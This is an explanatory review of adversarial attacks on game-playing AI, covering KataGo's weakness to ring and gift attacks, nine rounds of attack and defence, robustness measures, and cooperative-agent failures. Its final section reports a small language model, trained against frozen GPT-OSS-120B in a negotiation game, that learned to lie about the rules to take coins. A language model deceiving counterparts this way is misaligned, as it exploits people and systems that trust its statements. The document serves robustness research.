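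The adversary is likely to be bad at both tasks against a new program. As in its games against people, its search predicts the replies KataGo would make, so it repeatedly mispredicts those of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It also plays too badly to recover if the capture fails. Pelrine, by contrast, knows what he is trying to build and can change his plan when the program makes an unexpected move.

Better predictions might help the adversary, but Wang's team didn't test this because connecting the adversary's search to the other programs would have taken a lot of software work. The team member doubted that it would make much difference, because the adversary's own moves would still be the ones that worked best against KataGo.

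In a comment on the same essay, David Wu reports a more direct check of the victims' judgment. He set up ring positions by hand and looked at how Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo evaluated them. All three misjudged the positions badly, in the same way as KataGo. He thinks differences in style might make rings easier to produce against some programs than others, but that the low win rates mostly reflect the adversary's lack of training against these victims. This informal check doesn't give an error rate, but it avoids the main problem with zero-shot games, which is that their results depend on the adversary's skill.

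Together, the hand-built positions and the human wins are good evidence that a family of Go programs has this weakness. Ordinary opponents rarely expose it because they rarely build large rings.

### Is the network's design to blame?

If several programs developed by different groups make the same mistake, the mistake probably has a common cause. An obvious candidate is the convolutional neural network, which KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use. In each layer of such a network, a point on the board receives information only from itself and its immediate neighbors. Information from farther away has to pass from point to point over many layers.

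Wu's double-counting explanation, mentioned earlier, depends on this. He imagines each stone passing on a running total of the liberties found so far. For messages moving in one direction, a simple version of the rule is

$$m_i^{(t)} = \ell_i + m_{i-1}^{(t-1)}$$

where $m_i^{(t)}$ is the total that stone $i$ passes on at layer $t$, and $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties next to that stone. All totals start at zero. In a straight line of stones, the total stops growing once it includes every stone back to the end of the line. A ring has no end, so the total keeps growing. For example, if a ring has 20 stones and 10 liberties, the message goes around twice in 40 layers and reports 20 liberties.

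A network could avoid the error by tracking which liberties it had already counted, but this takes a more complex calculation. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in question occur in less than 0.1% of normal games, so learning that calculation would improve the network's performance in training very little. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

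He says he is more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right. As support, he points out that KataGo often judges a position correctly when the ring is broken but the group inside it is still surrounded. This counts against the essay's suggestion that KataGo misjudges any group that surrounds a living one. KataGo's judgment of many ring positions also changed sharply within two months of the project adding such positions to a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games. This is consistent with the network having seen too few examples, but it doesn't show what the network was computing before.

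### Testing a different kind of network

A vision transformer offers a way to test whether convolution causes the weakness. It divides its input into patches, and at each layer, every patch can use information from every other patch. The network can compare opposite sides of a ring this way without passing information from stone to stone. Wu had written that he didn't know whether such a network would do better, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

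Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a 16-layer vision transformer with two-by-two-point patches. They trained it entirely on games played by transformer networks, so it couldn't learn the flaw by imitating KataGo's games. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move and is superhuman with 65,536.

The transformer also won two of three games against professionals. FAR AI's web page *Vision transformer* explains that the loss followed mistakes in a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo had trouble with the same opening until its developer manually added positions from it to the training. The transformer trained without these positions and apparently developed the same weakness, so the two kinds of program may share a blind spot besides rings.

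The original cyclic adversary beat the transformer program in 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits. The gap between these figures understates the effect of the training, because the retrained adversary faced a much stronger opponent.

Pelrine also beat the program by hand at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues report that this was easier than any of his attacks on the December 2023 version of KataGo. He gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so the program could have escaped only by responding to the threat early.

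The experiment shows that changing the type of network doesn't remove the weakness, but it doesn't show that such attacks can be found with little compute. Retraining the adversary took an estimated 409 V100 days, about 73% of the 563 used to train the transformer program, and the adversary could already attack rings when retraining began.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional program with the same settings as the transformer. The adversary they had retrained against the transformer also worked well against this program, so the weakness it exploited wasn't unique to transformers. In both programs the weakness appeared early in training, and further training made them stronger players but also more vulnerable to the original adversary. The convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which may mean that transformers are slightly more robust.

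Results on small boards make it less likely that the transformer is vulnerable because 16 layers are too few to analyze a whole Go board, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid the problem. If depth were the limit, the transformer should do much better on a small board, but the retrained adversary still beat it on 13-by-13 boards. Tseng and colleagues also constructed an 11-by-11 position that it misjudged with 512 visits. Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance on average. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly as well.

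### What could the programs have in common?

*Vision transformer* states that the experiment rules out convolutional networks as the root cause of the weakness. That is right in the sense that a program without a convolutional network can still have the weakness. But convolution may still contribute to the problem in KataGo, since two kinds of network could make the same mistake for different reasons. The result is also consistent with part of Wu's explanation, because if large rings are rare in training, a transformer may also learn a shortcut that works for almost every other group.

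Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since it can leave shared misjudgments uncorrected. Among the vulnerable programs whose training is public, all learned by self-play, but they also use deep neural networks and tree search, and their training games contain few large rings. The transformer program shares all of these properties and also uses KataGo's input features and output layers, so the experiment can't show which of them matters.

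One result suggests that a network can have the flaw without learning from its own games. Tseng and colleagues cite Wu and others (2024), who trained a network that combines convolution with a transformer. It learned by imitating games played by humans and by convolutional programs. It handled a set of ring positions better than a comparable convolutional network, but still got some wrong. Some of its training games came from programs that may already have had the flaw, so self-play could still be responsible indirectly.

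A better test would keep the network and the search the same and change only the training. One copy would train by self-play and another against a varied population of opponents, until both reached a similar strength. If only the self-play copy misjudged rings, that would be good evidence that self-play causes the weakness. If both did, adding more ring positions to their training could show whether the rarity of rings was the problem.

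## Defences, and whether they remove the weakness

A defender who has seen how an adversary wins can train the victim until that adversary stops winning. This usually works, but an attacker can then freeze the improved victim and train a new adversary against it by the same method. A defence has removed the weakness only if newly trained adversaries also fail, or at least need far more training to win.

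Tseng and colleagues define a measure based on this idea. Take a victim with policy $\pi$ that uses a fixed amount of computing for each move. Its training-compute robustness at level $p$ is the smallest amount of computing that produces an adversary able to beat it in at least a fraction $1-p$ of games:

$$\rho_p(\pi) = \min_{\tau}\,\big\{\, C(\tau) \;:\; \Pr(\pi_\tau \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p \,\big\}$$

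Here $\tau$ is a way of training an adversary, $C(\tau)$ is the computing it requires, and $\pi_\tau$ is the adversary it produces, which is allowed no more computing per move than the victim. No one can try every way of training, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on this number, and a failed attack gives no lower limit. Tseng and colleagues usually express $C(\tau)$ as a share of the computing used to train the victim. A share near 100% would be unremarkable, because anyone with that much computing can train an equally strong player.

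### Retraining the robot runner

Gleave and colleagues tried the simplest defence on the runner in You Shall Not Pass. They fixed the policy of the adversary that writhes on the ground and let the runner train against it. One copy of the runner trained against only this adversary. Another trained against either the adversary or an ordinary blocker, chosen at random before each game. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10% against both copies.

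The copy that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to get past an ordinary blocker. The copy with mixed training did better, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from just under half before that training. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on features of its opponent that help against an ordinary blocker but are easy for an adversary to manipulate.

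They then repeated the attack against each retrained runner. The new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had, and they also beat the original runner. However, the old adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones tripped it by lying flat on the ground.

Gleave and colleagues conclude that retraining protected the runner from being confused, which left physical interference as the adversary's best option. They think repeating the defence might protect against a wider range of adversaries. The adversary's change in tactics supports this, but the evidence comes from one game and one round of retraining. The retrained runner also still trips over an opponent lying on the floor, which a competent runner would avoid.

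### Training KataGo on ring positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began a similar defence in December 2022, soon after the cyclic attack became known. He started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack, and increased the share as online players found other kinds of ring. KataGo plays both sides of these games, so it practises with rings without facing the adversary. The method takes little computing, but it covers only the positions that someone thought to include.

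The original cyclic adversary eventually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against KataGo's May 2023 network, which had been learning from ring positions for five months. After another 168 million training steps, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) at 4,096 visits, and FAR AI reports that it still used a cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues later attacked two newer networks. The last column gives the adversary's total training as a share of the network's.

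| KataGo network | Training on ring positions | Type of attack | KataGo's visits a move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
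| May 2024 | 1.4 years | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

These shares are based on a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than the one Wang and colleagues used. Under the higher estimate, the original cyclic adversary's share is 10% instead of 14%.

The cyclic adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside its ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer rings that worked, so the adversary had to specialize. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary and the gift adversary to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary won none of its 200 games at 512 visits.

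KataGo now resisted every adversary it had trained to resist. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 V100 days against the May 2024 network. This produced the adversary with the larger ring, which won most of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. They stopped while its win rate was still rising, because training against a victim that searches so much had come to require a lot of compute.

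For comparison, KataGo's own training between December 2023 and May 2024 took about 8,000 V100 GPU-days, though most of that compute presumably went into improving its general play.

The adversary with the larger ring can also beat older networks. It won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the adversary that had trained against that network. The December network was therefore already weak against larger rings, and the earlier attack exploited this weakness less effectively. People can use the larger ring too. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's website, Kellin Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the earlier cyclic attack against the December network at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he beat it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

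### The gift attack

The gift attack shows that KataGo's weaknesses are not limited to rings. It begins when KataGo adds a second stone to one that the adversary can already capture. The adversary takes both with a single stone. KataGo can't immediately take that stone back, because this would return the board to its position before KataGo added the second stone, which the superko rule forbids. KataGo has to play somewhere else first, and the adversary uses the extra move to save a group that should have died.

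In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and then repeated the offer in two parts of the board. At move 263 the adversary completed one eye of a dead group, so giving up any more stones there would let it make a second. KataGo offered the stones anyway at move 344. It still seemed to be ahead, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the other side of the board and fell behind.

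Tseng and colleagues find the mistake strange because KataGo trained under superko rules and its input marks the moves that these rules forbid. The gift would not help KataGo even without such a rule. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, Wu says that superko hardly ever affects which move is best and that similar shapes occur in normal games without causing trouble. When he changed the superko rule in the gift positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as harmless and does so even in the rare order of moves where it is not.

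A search of moderate size can correct the error, because the damage appears within two or three moves, much sooner than with a ring.

Wu found that older KataGo networks also misevaluate the gift positions, although the gift adversary did poorly against them. As with rings, the flaw seems to be present in more networks than this one adversary can exploit.

Tseng and colleagues probably found the gift attack because they started from an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to build rings. They hoped it would explore other methods. They also had to intervene at one stage of training, when the adversary was dragging out 59% of its games to the move limit. They scored these games as heavy losses to make it stop.

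### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If every defence leaves room for another attack, an obvious response is to keep alternating between the two. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds, starting with Latest and the original cyclic adversary. Each round had two parts:

1. The victim trained against a frozen copy of the newest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest.
2. The adversary then trained by victim-play against a frozen copy of the improved victim.

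Self-play supplied about 90% of the victim's training data, because the victim learned from both sides' moves in those games but only from its own moves in games against the adversary. The researchers chose this mix after preliminary tests. Using much more data from games against the adversary often weakened the victim's play, and using much less made it slower to learn a defence.

The table shows how much compute each part took. The last column gives the largest amount of search the victim used while the adversary trained against it.

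| Round | Defence, in V100 days | Attack, in V100 days | Victim's visits a move by the end of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

In every round, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the newest adversary with 256 visits. It rarely won all of them, even though these adversaries are bad Go players, and it stayed vulnerable when it used very little search.

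The final victim also beat all the earlier adversaries. The researchers think this happened because its store of recent games was large enough to hold games from every round, so it kept practising against old attacks while it learned to resist new ones. They had not planned this. The adversaries' stores kept no games from earlier rounds, but a new adversary could usually still beat the older victims.

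All nine adversaries captured rings. They differed mainly in the group inside the ring, which was very large in the second round and close to the smallest possible in the ninth. To a human player these are small variations, and anyone who could beat one of the adversaries could almost certainly beat them all.

Tseng and colleagues tested the final victim against three adversaries it had not trained against. The ninth-round adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained against the victim only at 512 visits or fewer. The other two had no access to the victims from rounds one to eight. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. It learned a new kind of cyclic attack that leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

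The third adversary's training started from the finished cyclic adversary, and it passes on its first few moves. *Iterated adversarial training*, also on FAR AI's website, reports that this adversary won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

The attack rounds used 18 times as much compute as the defence rounds. The adversary has to find a new attack, which takes many more games than the victim needs to learn from examples of one that already works. A mistake in planning the fourth round added to the total. The researchers think they could have saved 420 V100 days by starting the adversary against a victim with very little search.

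Training the ninth adversary took an estimated 26% of the total computing used to train the final victim. The adversary that leaves its stones open to capture took 5%, and the one that passes took 9%. These percentages understate how much computing the attacks took relative to the defence, because about three quarters of the final victim's computing went into KataGo's original training, which was not meant to resist attacks. Turning Latest into the final victim took about 4,400 V100 days, nearly all of them spent on training adversaries. The 5% adversary took 1,401 V100 days, about a third as much.

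The middle rounds also show that a failed attack can make a victim look robust when it isn't. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly when their victims used 16 or more visits, but the ninth adversary beat all three victims, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining the first method that partly worked.

### Why each defence covers so little

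In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu argues that which ring an adversary uses is mostly an accident. Rings can be large or small, with or without an eye, and solid or loosely connected. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided, and the surrounding groups can have many liberties or few. These differences combine into an enormous number of situations. Once an adversary finds one or two that work, it has little incentive in training to find others, so training against it doesn't cover most of them.

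Ordinary fights between large groups are as varied as rings, but self-play produces plenty of examples of such fights. Wu thinks KataGo learns too little about rings from ordinary fights, and that self-play produces too few rings for KataGo to learn about them separately.

People need far fewer examples. A player can usually escape every adversary described so far, except the one that leaves its stones open to capture, by capturing the group inside the ring before losing the ring. Against that one, the player has to avoid filling the ring's own last liberty. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could make the right decisions against their attacks virtually every time.

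They use this to define a standard they call human robustness. In the definition, an observer who knows everything about a game can hand control to a person of ordinary skill at any point. A program is human-robust if the person could not consistently and deliberately do much better than the program would have. The person has not seen how the game ends, so the comparison does not depend on hindsight. None of the defended programs meets this standard.

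### The case for more training

The defences made KataGo harder to attack, especially when it searches a lot. The original cyclic adversary was trained for 2,223 V100 days and won 97% of games against Latest at 4,096 visits. Against the May 2024 network, an adversary trained for 3,671 V100 days won 75%. Against the final victim of the nine rounds, an adversary trained for 2,434 V100 days won 5%, and one trained for 7,337 won 59%. So attackers needed roughly two to three times as much computing to win most of their games, and still won less often than before.

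The benefit was smaller when KataGo searched less. After 500 V100 days of training, one new adversary was winning more than 60% of its games against the final victim at 256 visits. This was less training than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit Latest.

Tseng and colleagues also measured how quickly victims improve with more search. As a baseline, they played each victim against a copy of itself, increasing the victim's search while keeping the copy's fixed. Against the gift adversary and the one that leaves its stones open to capture, the defended victims improved about as fast as this baseline or faster. Against the strongest cyclic adversaries, which play at an amateur level, they improved more slowly and needed more search to win than they did against their own copies.

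It is hard to tell whether longer training would have made the weaker attacks succeed more often. The adversary that won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits had stopped improving by the end of its training. But the original cyclic adversary also made little progress for several hundred V100 GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against a victim using a lot of search.

The best argument for more training is that stopping known attacks takes little compute. The nine defence rounds together took 282 V100 days, about 1.3% of the compute used to train Latest. KataGo also learned to resist the attacks found in late 2023 faster than it had learned to resist the original one, so some of its earlier practice with rings may have carried over. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. Building that collection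 would require ways to find attacks with less compute, since finding them took most of the computing.

More training of this kind may also make the program weaker at ordinary Go. With both sides using 4,096 visits, Latest won 66% of its games against the final victim, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Wu has used far fewer games from attack positions in KataGo's training, partly because he gives more weight to general strength.

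Another option is to let the victim keep learning while it is in use, so that the attacker would face a policy that keeps changing. Tseng and colleagues mention this but did not test it. It would also conflict with the usual practice of freezing a system after checking it.

Attacking newer KataGo networks would be a natural way to test the effect of more training. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the project's first 28-block network, released in May 2024, because their software would have needed substantial changes. KataGo's training website lists a 40-block network, added in April 2026, as the strongest so far. The latest network from the main training run has had 13.3 billion training steps, compared with 10.0 billion for a different May 2024 network that Tseng and colleagues did attack.

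No one appears to have published an attempt to train an adversary against any of these newer networks. Their higher ratings do not measure resistance to adversaries, because the project calculates ratings only from games between KataGo networks.

### Populations and response oracles

Some training methods include a search for exploiters. In population training, an agent learns against many different opponents instead of copies of itself. Gleave and colleagues recommend a version that keeps adding new agents and trains each one against a fixed opponent for a long time, so that it can find a method far from normal play. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, learned in a league that included agents trained to find its weaknesses.

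Tseng and colleagues call population methods promising and cite Czempin and Gleave (2022), who tested one such method in two simple games. They trained new adversaries against the defended victim, which is the right kind of test for a defence. The new adversaries needed more training to beat a victim that had learned against a population of opponents, and larger populations gave more protection, but the adversaries could still beat it.

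Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a more systematic version. It keeps a collection of policies for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Play the policies against one another and record the average results.
2. Find the equilibrium of the smaller game in which each player may only choose from its own collection. This gives a mixture $\sigma$ of policies for each player.
3. Train a best response $b(\sigma)$ to each player's mixture, and add it to the other player's collection.

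If neither best response gains anything, the two mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game, and no opponent can exploit them. This guarantee covers opponents that nobody has thought of, because by definition no opponent does better against a mixture than a best response to it.

In a large game, however, step 3 uses reinforcement learning and finds only an approximate best response. If it finds no improvement, the mixture may be safe or the search may have failed. Step 3 is also essentially the attack half of the nine-round experiment, which used far more compute than the defence half. PSRO might well discover rings in Go and train a program to handle them, as Tseng and colleagues suggest, but finding each attack would still take that compute.

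### Methods that aim at an equilibrium

Poker programs often use counterfactual regret minimization. At each decision, the method adds up how much better each available action would have done in past games, a total called regret, and then chooses actions with more regret more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its policies over time approaches an equilibrium. Libratus, which was built on this approach, beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em.

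A program that computes its equilibrium for a simplified version of the game can still be very exploitable, like the poker programs that Lisý and Bowling tested.

DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, aims at an equilibrium without simplifying the game in this way. Stratego's game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, according to Tseng and colleagues, so no one can calculate DeepNash's exploitability exactly. Its learning method, R-NaD, counters the cycling of ordinary self-play by penalizing a policy $\pi$ for moving too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

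$$\text{reward} \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term measures how much the two policies differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reference is an earlier copy of the policy, which R-NaD replaces with the current one every $K$ updates.

Savcı compares this with a reference that follows the policy's running average. Savcı calculates exploitability exactly for the small matrix games and poker games, but for the games that need neural networks, including Connect Four and Othello, freezes each policy and trains a new opponent against it.

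A method that aims at an equilibrium can still produce a policy far from one. With a common setting, $K = 200$, 10 of 40 R-NaD runs collapsed into an exploitable policy because a reference that was too old pulled the policy back. None of the 40 runs with a comparable running average collapsed. The two methods did equally well at their best settings, and their collapse rates across all the settings tested were too close to distinguish statistically. Both were far more robust than self-play without a reference or with a reference that never changes.

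The exact calculations also support this. On some matrix games, a standard method reduced exploitability to about $10^{-7}$, so a worst-case opponent could gain almost nothing. When Savcı made the pull towards the running average too strong in larger games, exploitability stopped falling at about $10^{-1}$. The policy had stopped changing, so anyone who didn't measure its exploitability might have thought it was finished.

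It is unclear how much these methods would help KataGo. They mainly stop a policy from cycling between strategies, but KataGo's trouble with rings seems to come from misjudging positions that are rare in its training games. A better learning rule cannot correct this unless the training games include enough of those positions. PSRO has an advantage because it trains opponents to look for such positions.

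### Provable defences

A proof that no opponent can exploit a policy would show that the weakness is gone, without having to list the possible opponents. In small games, calculating exploitability exactly already provides such a proof. Liu and colleagues, who studied partly hijacked robots, also prove that adversarial training can converge to the most robust victim policy if the victim and its adversary learn at suitably different speeds.

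Such proofs usually concern games small enough to treat each state separately. Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions, so a Go program has to judge nearly all of them by generalizing from others. A useful guarantee for KataGo would have to bound its generalization errors, including errors about rings of stones that no one has yet played.

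## Cooperative partners and language-model agents

KataGo and the wrestling robots play zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Many agents that people want to use, such as drivers, kitchen helpers and purchasing agents, share some interests with their counterparts, so both can do well or both can do badly. Such agents can still fail with a counterpart they have never met, but a low score is much weaker evidence of a flaw than it is in a zero-sum game.

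### A driving game

Two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment, and each either yields or goes. The table gives the first driver's score, then the second's.

| | Second driver yields | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First driver goes | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose a driver who always yields has only met other drivers who yield, and has scored 3 each time. The driver then meets someone who never stops, and scores 1. The driver could not have avoided this drop, because the only other option was to go, which would have scored −10. The result looks like a partner-specific vulnerability because the score fell by two thirds with a counterpart outside the reference set, but yielding was still the best available reply.

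The measure that captures this is regret, the gap between what the best reply to a counterpart would have scored and what the agent actually scored. For a policy $\pi$ and a counterpart $\sigma$,

$$R(\pi,\sigma) = \max_{\pi'} U(\pi',\sigma) - U(\pi,\sigma)$$

where $U$ is the average score. The yielding driver has a regret of 0 with the driver who never stops. With another yielding driver, the regret is 1, because going would have scored 4 instead of 3. So this driver's lower score is the one that nobody could have improved on.

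The same game shows why Gleave and colleagues used only zero-sum contests for their robots. In one equilibrium of the driving game, both drivers yield at random 11 times in 12, and each averages 2.83. If one driver switches to going every time, he still averages 2.83, but the other's average drops to 0.08. This could not happen in a zero-sum game, where an equilibrium policy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. In games that aren't zero-sum, an adversary that lowers its victim's score therefore hasn't necessarily found a mistake in the victim's policy.

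A frozen policy also affects what others learn to do. Someone who trains against a frozen driver that always yields will learn to go, and will score 4 to the victim's 1. If the frozen driver always goes, the learner will yield and the scores will be reversed. Regret is calculated with the counterpart's policy held fixed, so it ignores how a different policy might have taught the counterpart to behave better.

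Agents can also fail together without one exploiting the other. Suppose drivers in one country yield to whoever is on their right, and drivers in another yield to whoever is on their left. When two drivers from the same country meet, one yields and the other goes, so over many crossings each averages a payoff of 2.5. When drivers from different countries meet, half the time both yield and half the time both go, so each averages −3.5. Either driver could have averaged 2.5 by adopting the other's rule, so the failure is avoidable. It is a failure of coordination rather than exploitation, because neither driver gained from the other's loss and neither was trained to cause it.

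### Unfamiliar teammates

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of working with teammates one has never met, without agreeing on a plan first. A common difficulty is that agents that learn together come to depend on one another's habits. Lanctot and others treated this in 2017 as a kind of overfitting, where an agent adapts to its training partners instead of learning the task.

In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) measured how badly agents can do with new teammates and tried to improve the worst case. The usual approach is to train an agent with a varied set of partners, each equally often. Their method instead keeps shifting the mix during training towards the partners the agent currently does worst with, while the agent learns to cope with the new mix. One version defines "worst" as the lowest score, and the other as the highest regret.

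They first tested both versions on three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players score 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. The training partners were nine simple policies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move.

The agent trained to maximize its lowest score learned mostly to defect. This guaranteed it 3 points in total, the most any agent can guarantee, because a partner might always defect. But with some partners it scored 9 points less than the best reply would have, and Villin and colleagues note that it had not learned how to respond when the other player cooperated. The agent trained to minimize its regret, meaning its shortfall from the best reply, had a slightly lower worst score, 2.26, but its largest regret was only 3.79. Training only for the worst case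 can therefore make an agent needlessly bad with other partners.

The second task was a cooking game in which two players share a small kitchen and earn 20 points each for every tomato soup they deliver. Each sees only part of the kitchen, and they can easily block each other. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners that differed in how much they cared about the other player's reward and about avoiding losses. They used the same procedure with a different random seed to make a second, hidden set of partners for testing. The table gives each method's average over three training runs.

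| How the agent trained | Average score, training partners | Worst score, training partners | Average score, new partners | Worst score, new partners | Largest regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners shifted towards the lowest score | 267 | 225 | 196 | 66 | 266 |
| Partners shifted towards the highest regret | 232 | 144 | 172 | 65 | 248 |
| Every partner equally often | 210 | 97 | 151 | 34 | 327 |
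| Past copies of itself | 130 | 0 | 152 | 17 | 370 |
| Current copies of itself | 125 | 16 | 117 | 7 | 368 |
| No training (random moves) | 43 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 445 |

Self-play agents, which had trained only with copies of themselves, delivered almost no soups with some partners. Higher scores were possible with at least one of these partners, since an agent trained specifically for it earned 368 points more than the self-play agent, or about 18 soups (last column). The true loss may be larger, because the specially trained agents only approximate the best reply.

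Choosing the partners carefully helped a great deal but did not solve the problem. The best method's worst score fell from 225 with its training partners to 66 with new ones, even though the same procedure had produced both sets. With a third set, from the public benchmark Melting Pot, its worst score was again 225. How robust an agent looks therefore depends heavily on which partners the testers use, even when nobody has designed a partner to cause trouble.

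Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new partners. If every new partner is within a distance $\epsilon$ of some training partner, measured by how much their action probabilities differ, an agent's score with the new partner differs from its score with that training partner by less than

$$\frac{\epsilon\, T^2\, \lVert\rho\rVert_\infty}{2}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\lVert\rho\rVert_\infty$ is the largest reward possible in one step. In their prisoner's dilemma tests, $\epsilon$ was 0.5, $T$ was 3 and the largest reward was 5, so the bound is 11.25 points in a game where no one can score more than 15. The bound grows with the square of the game's length, so it says very little about a long game unless the new partner is almost identical to an old one.

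These are coordination failures. Both cooks earn the same reward for each soup, so a partner who gets in the way loses as much as the agent does. Finding exploitation requires a task where a counterpart can profit from the agent's mistakes, and a counterpart trained to do so.

### Training a small model against a frozen large one

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, ran this experiment on language models. Their victim was GPT-OSS-120B, a frozen OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, with about 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network). The learner was a version of Qwen 2.5 with only 7 billion parameters.

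The two models played a game called Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, the players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player whose hand wins and 1 point each to the other. After each player sends one message, both state how many coins they want to keep. If the demands add up to more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their demands. Both hands and demands become public before the next round.

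The players do best overall if they describe their hands honestly and let the winner take all the coins. Each player holds the winning hand about half the time.

| First player | Second player | First player's average per round | Second player's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the coins to the winning hand | Leaves the coins to the winning hand | 50 | 50 |
| Always demands all ten | Always demands all ten | 27.5 | 27.5 |
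| Leaves the coins to the winning hand | Always demands all ten | 25 | 52.5 |

The third row makes this a social dilemma, a situation where each player gains by being selfish but both do worse if both are selfish. A selfish player earns 52.5 against a generous one, slightly more than the 50 it would get by cooperating.

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes language models towards the second row. Piche and colleagues trained several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play on this game, on the prisoner's dilemma and on a version of the coin game without messages. All of them became greedy. In Trust-and-Split, the models still told the truth about their hands but demanded all the coins.

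Against GPT-OSS-120B, the learner received a reward only for its own points. It did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to gain at the larger model's expense, and the gap kept widening. Piche and colleagues plot the two rewards without stating final figures, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. They ran the training with three random seeds, and each run took about 56 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

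In its conversations, the learner sometimes did this by lying about the rules. When it held scissors and the other player held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and the other player should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. In the example that Piche and colleagues examine, the victim's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not address whether the other player might be deceiving it.

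A similar attack worked on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, also at low reasoning effort. The learner took about 150 training steps to begin to improve, and it told the same lie at least once. Piche and colleagues trained only one learner against this model, at a cost of about $300, because it runs only through OpenAI's paid service.

### Blind spot or over-cooperation?

The driving game helps to separate two things that happened to GPT-OSS-120B. The first is that it gave way to a greedy player. In the table above, a player who honestly leaves the coins to the winning hand averages 25 points a round against someone who always demands everything. The best reply is to demand everything too, which averages 27.5, so the avoidable loss is only 2.5 points. The victim earns half what two cooperators would, but most of that loss comes from having a partner who is always greedy, and no reply could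 recover it.

The second is that the victim believed a lie. Suppose it holds rock, accepts that scissors beat rock, and asks for nothing. It then earns 0 in a round where demanding all ten coins would have earned 50. If this happened in every round that the victim should have won, it would average 0 instead of 27.5. The victim could avoid that loss without any skill at negotiation, just by remembering that rock beats scissors.

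So the deception is the better candidate for a real vulnerability. It still differs from KataGo's trouble with rings. GPT-OSS-120B had no special training in Trust-and-Split, and Piche and colleagues do not report its results against a range of ordinary partners, so there is no reference set on which it is known to have done well. It was also playing with little reasoning, so the pass attack, which a little search defeated, may be a closer comparison. Repeating the attack at high reasoning effort would show whether the model fails only when it reasons little.

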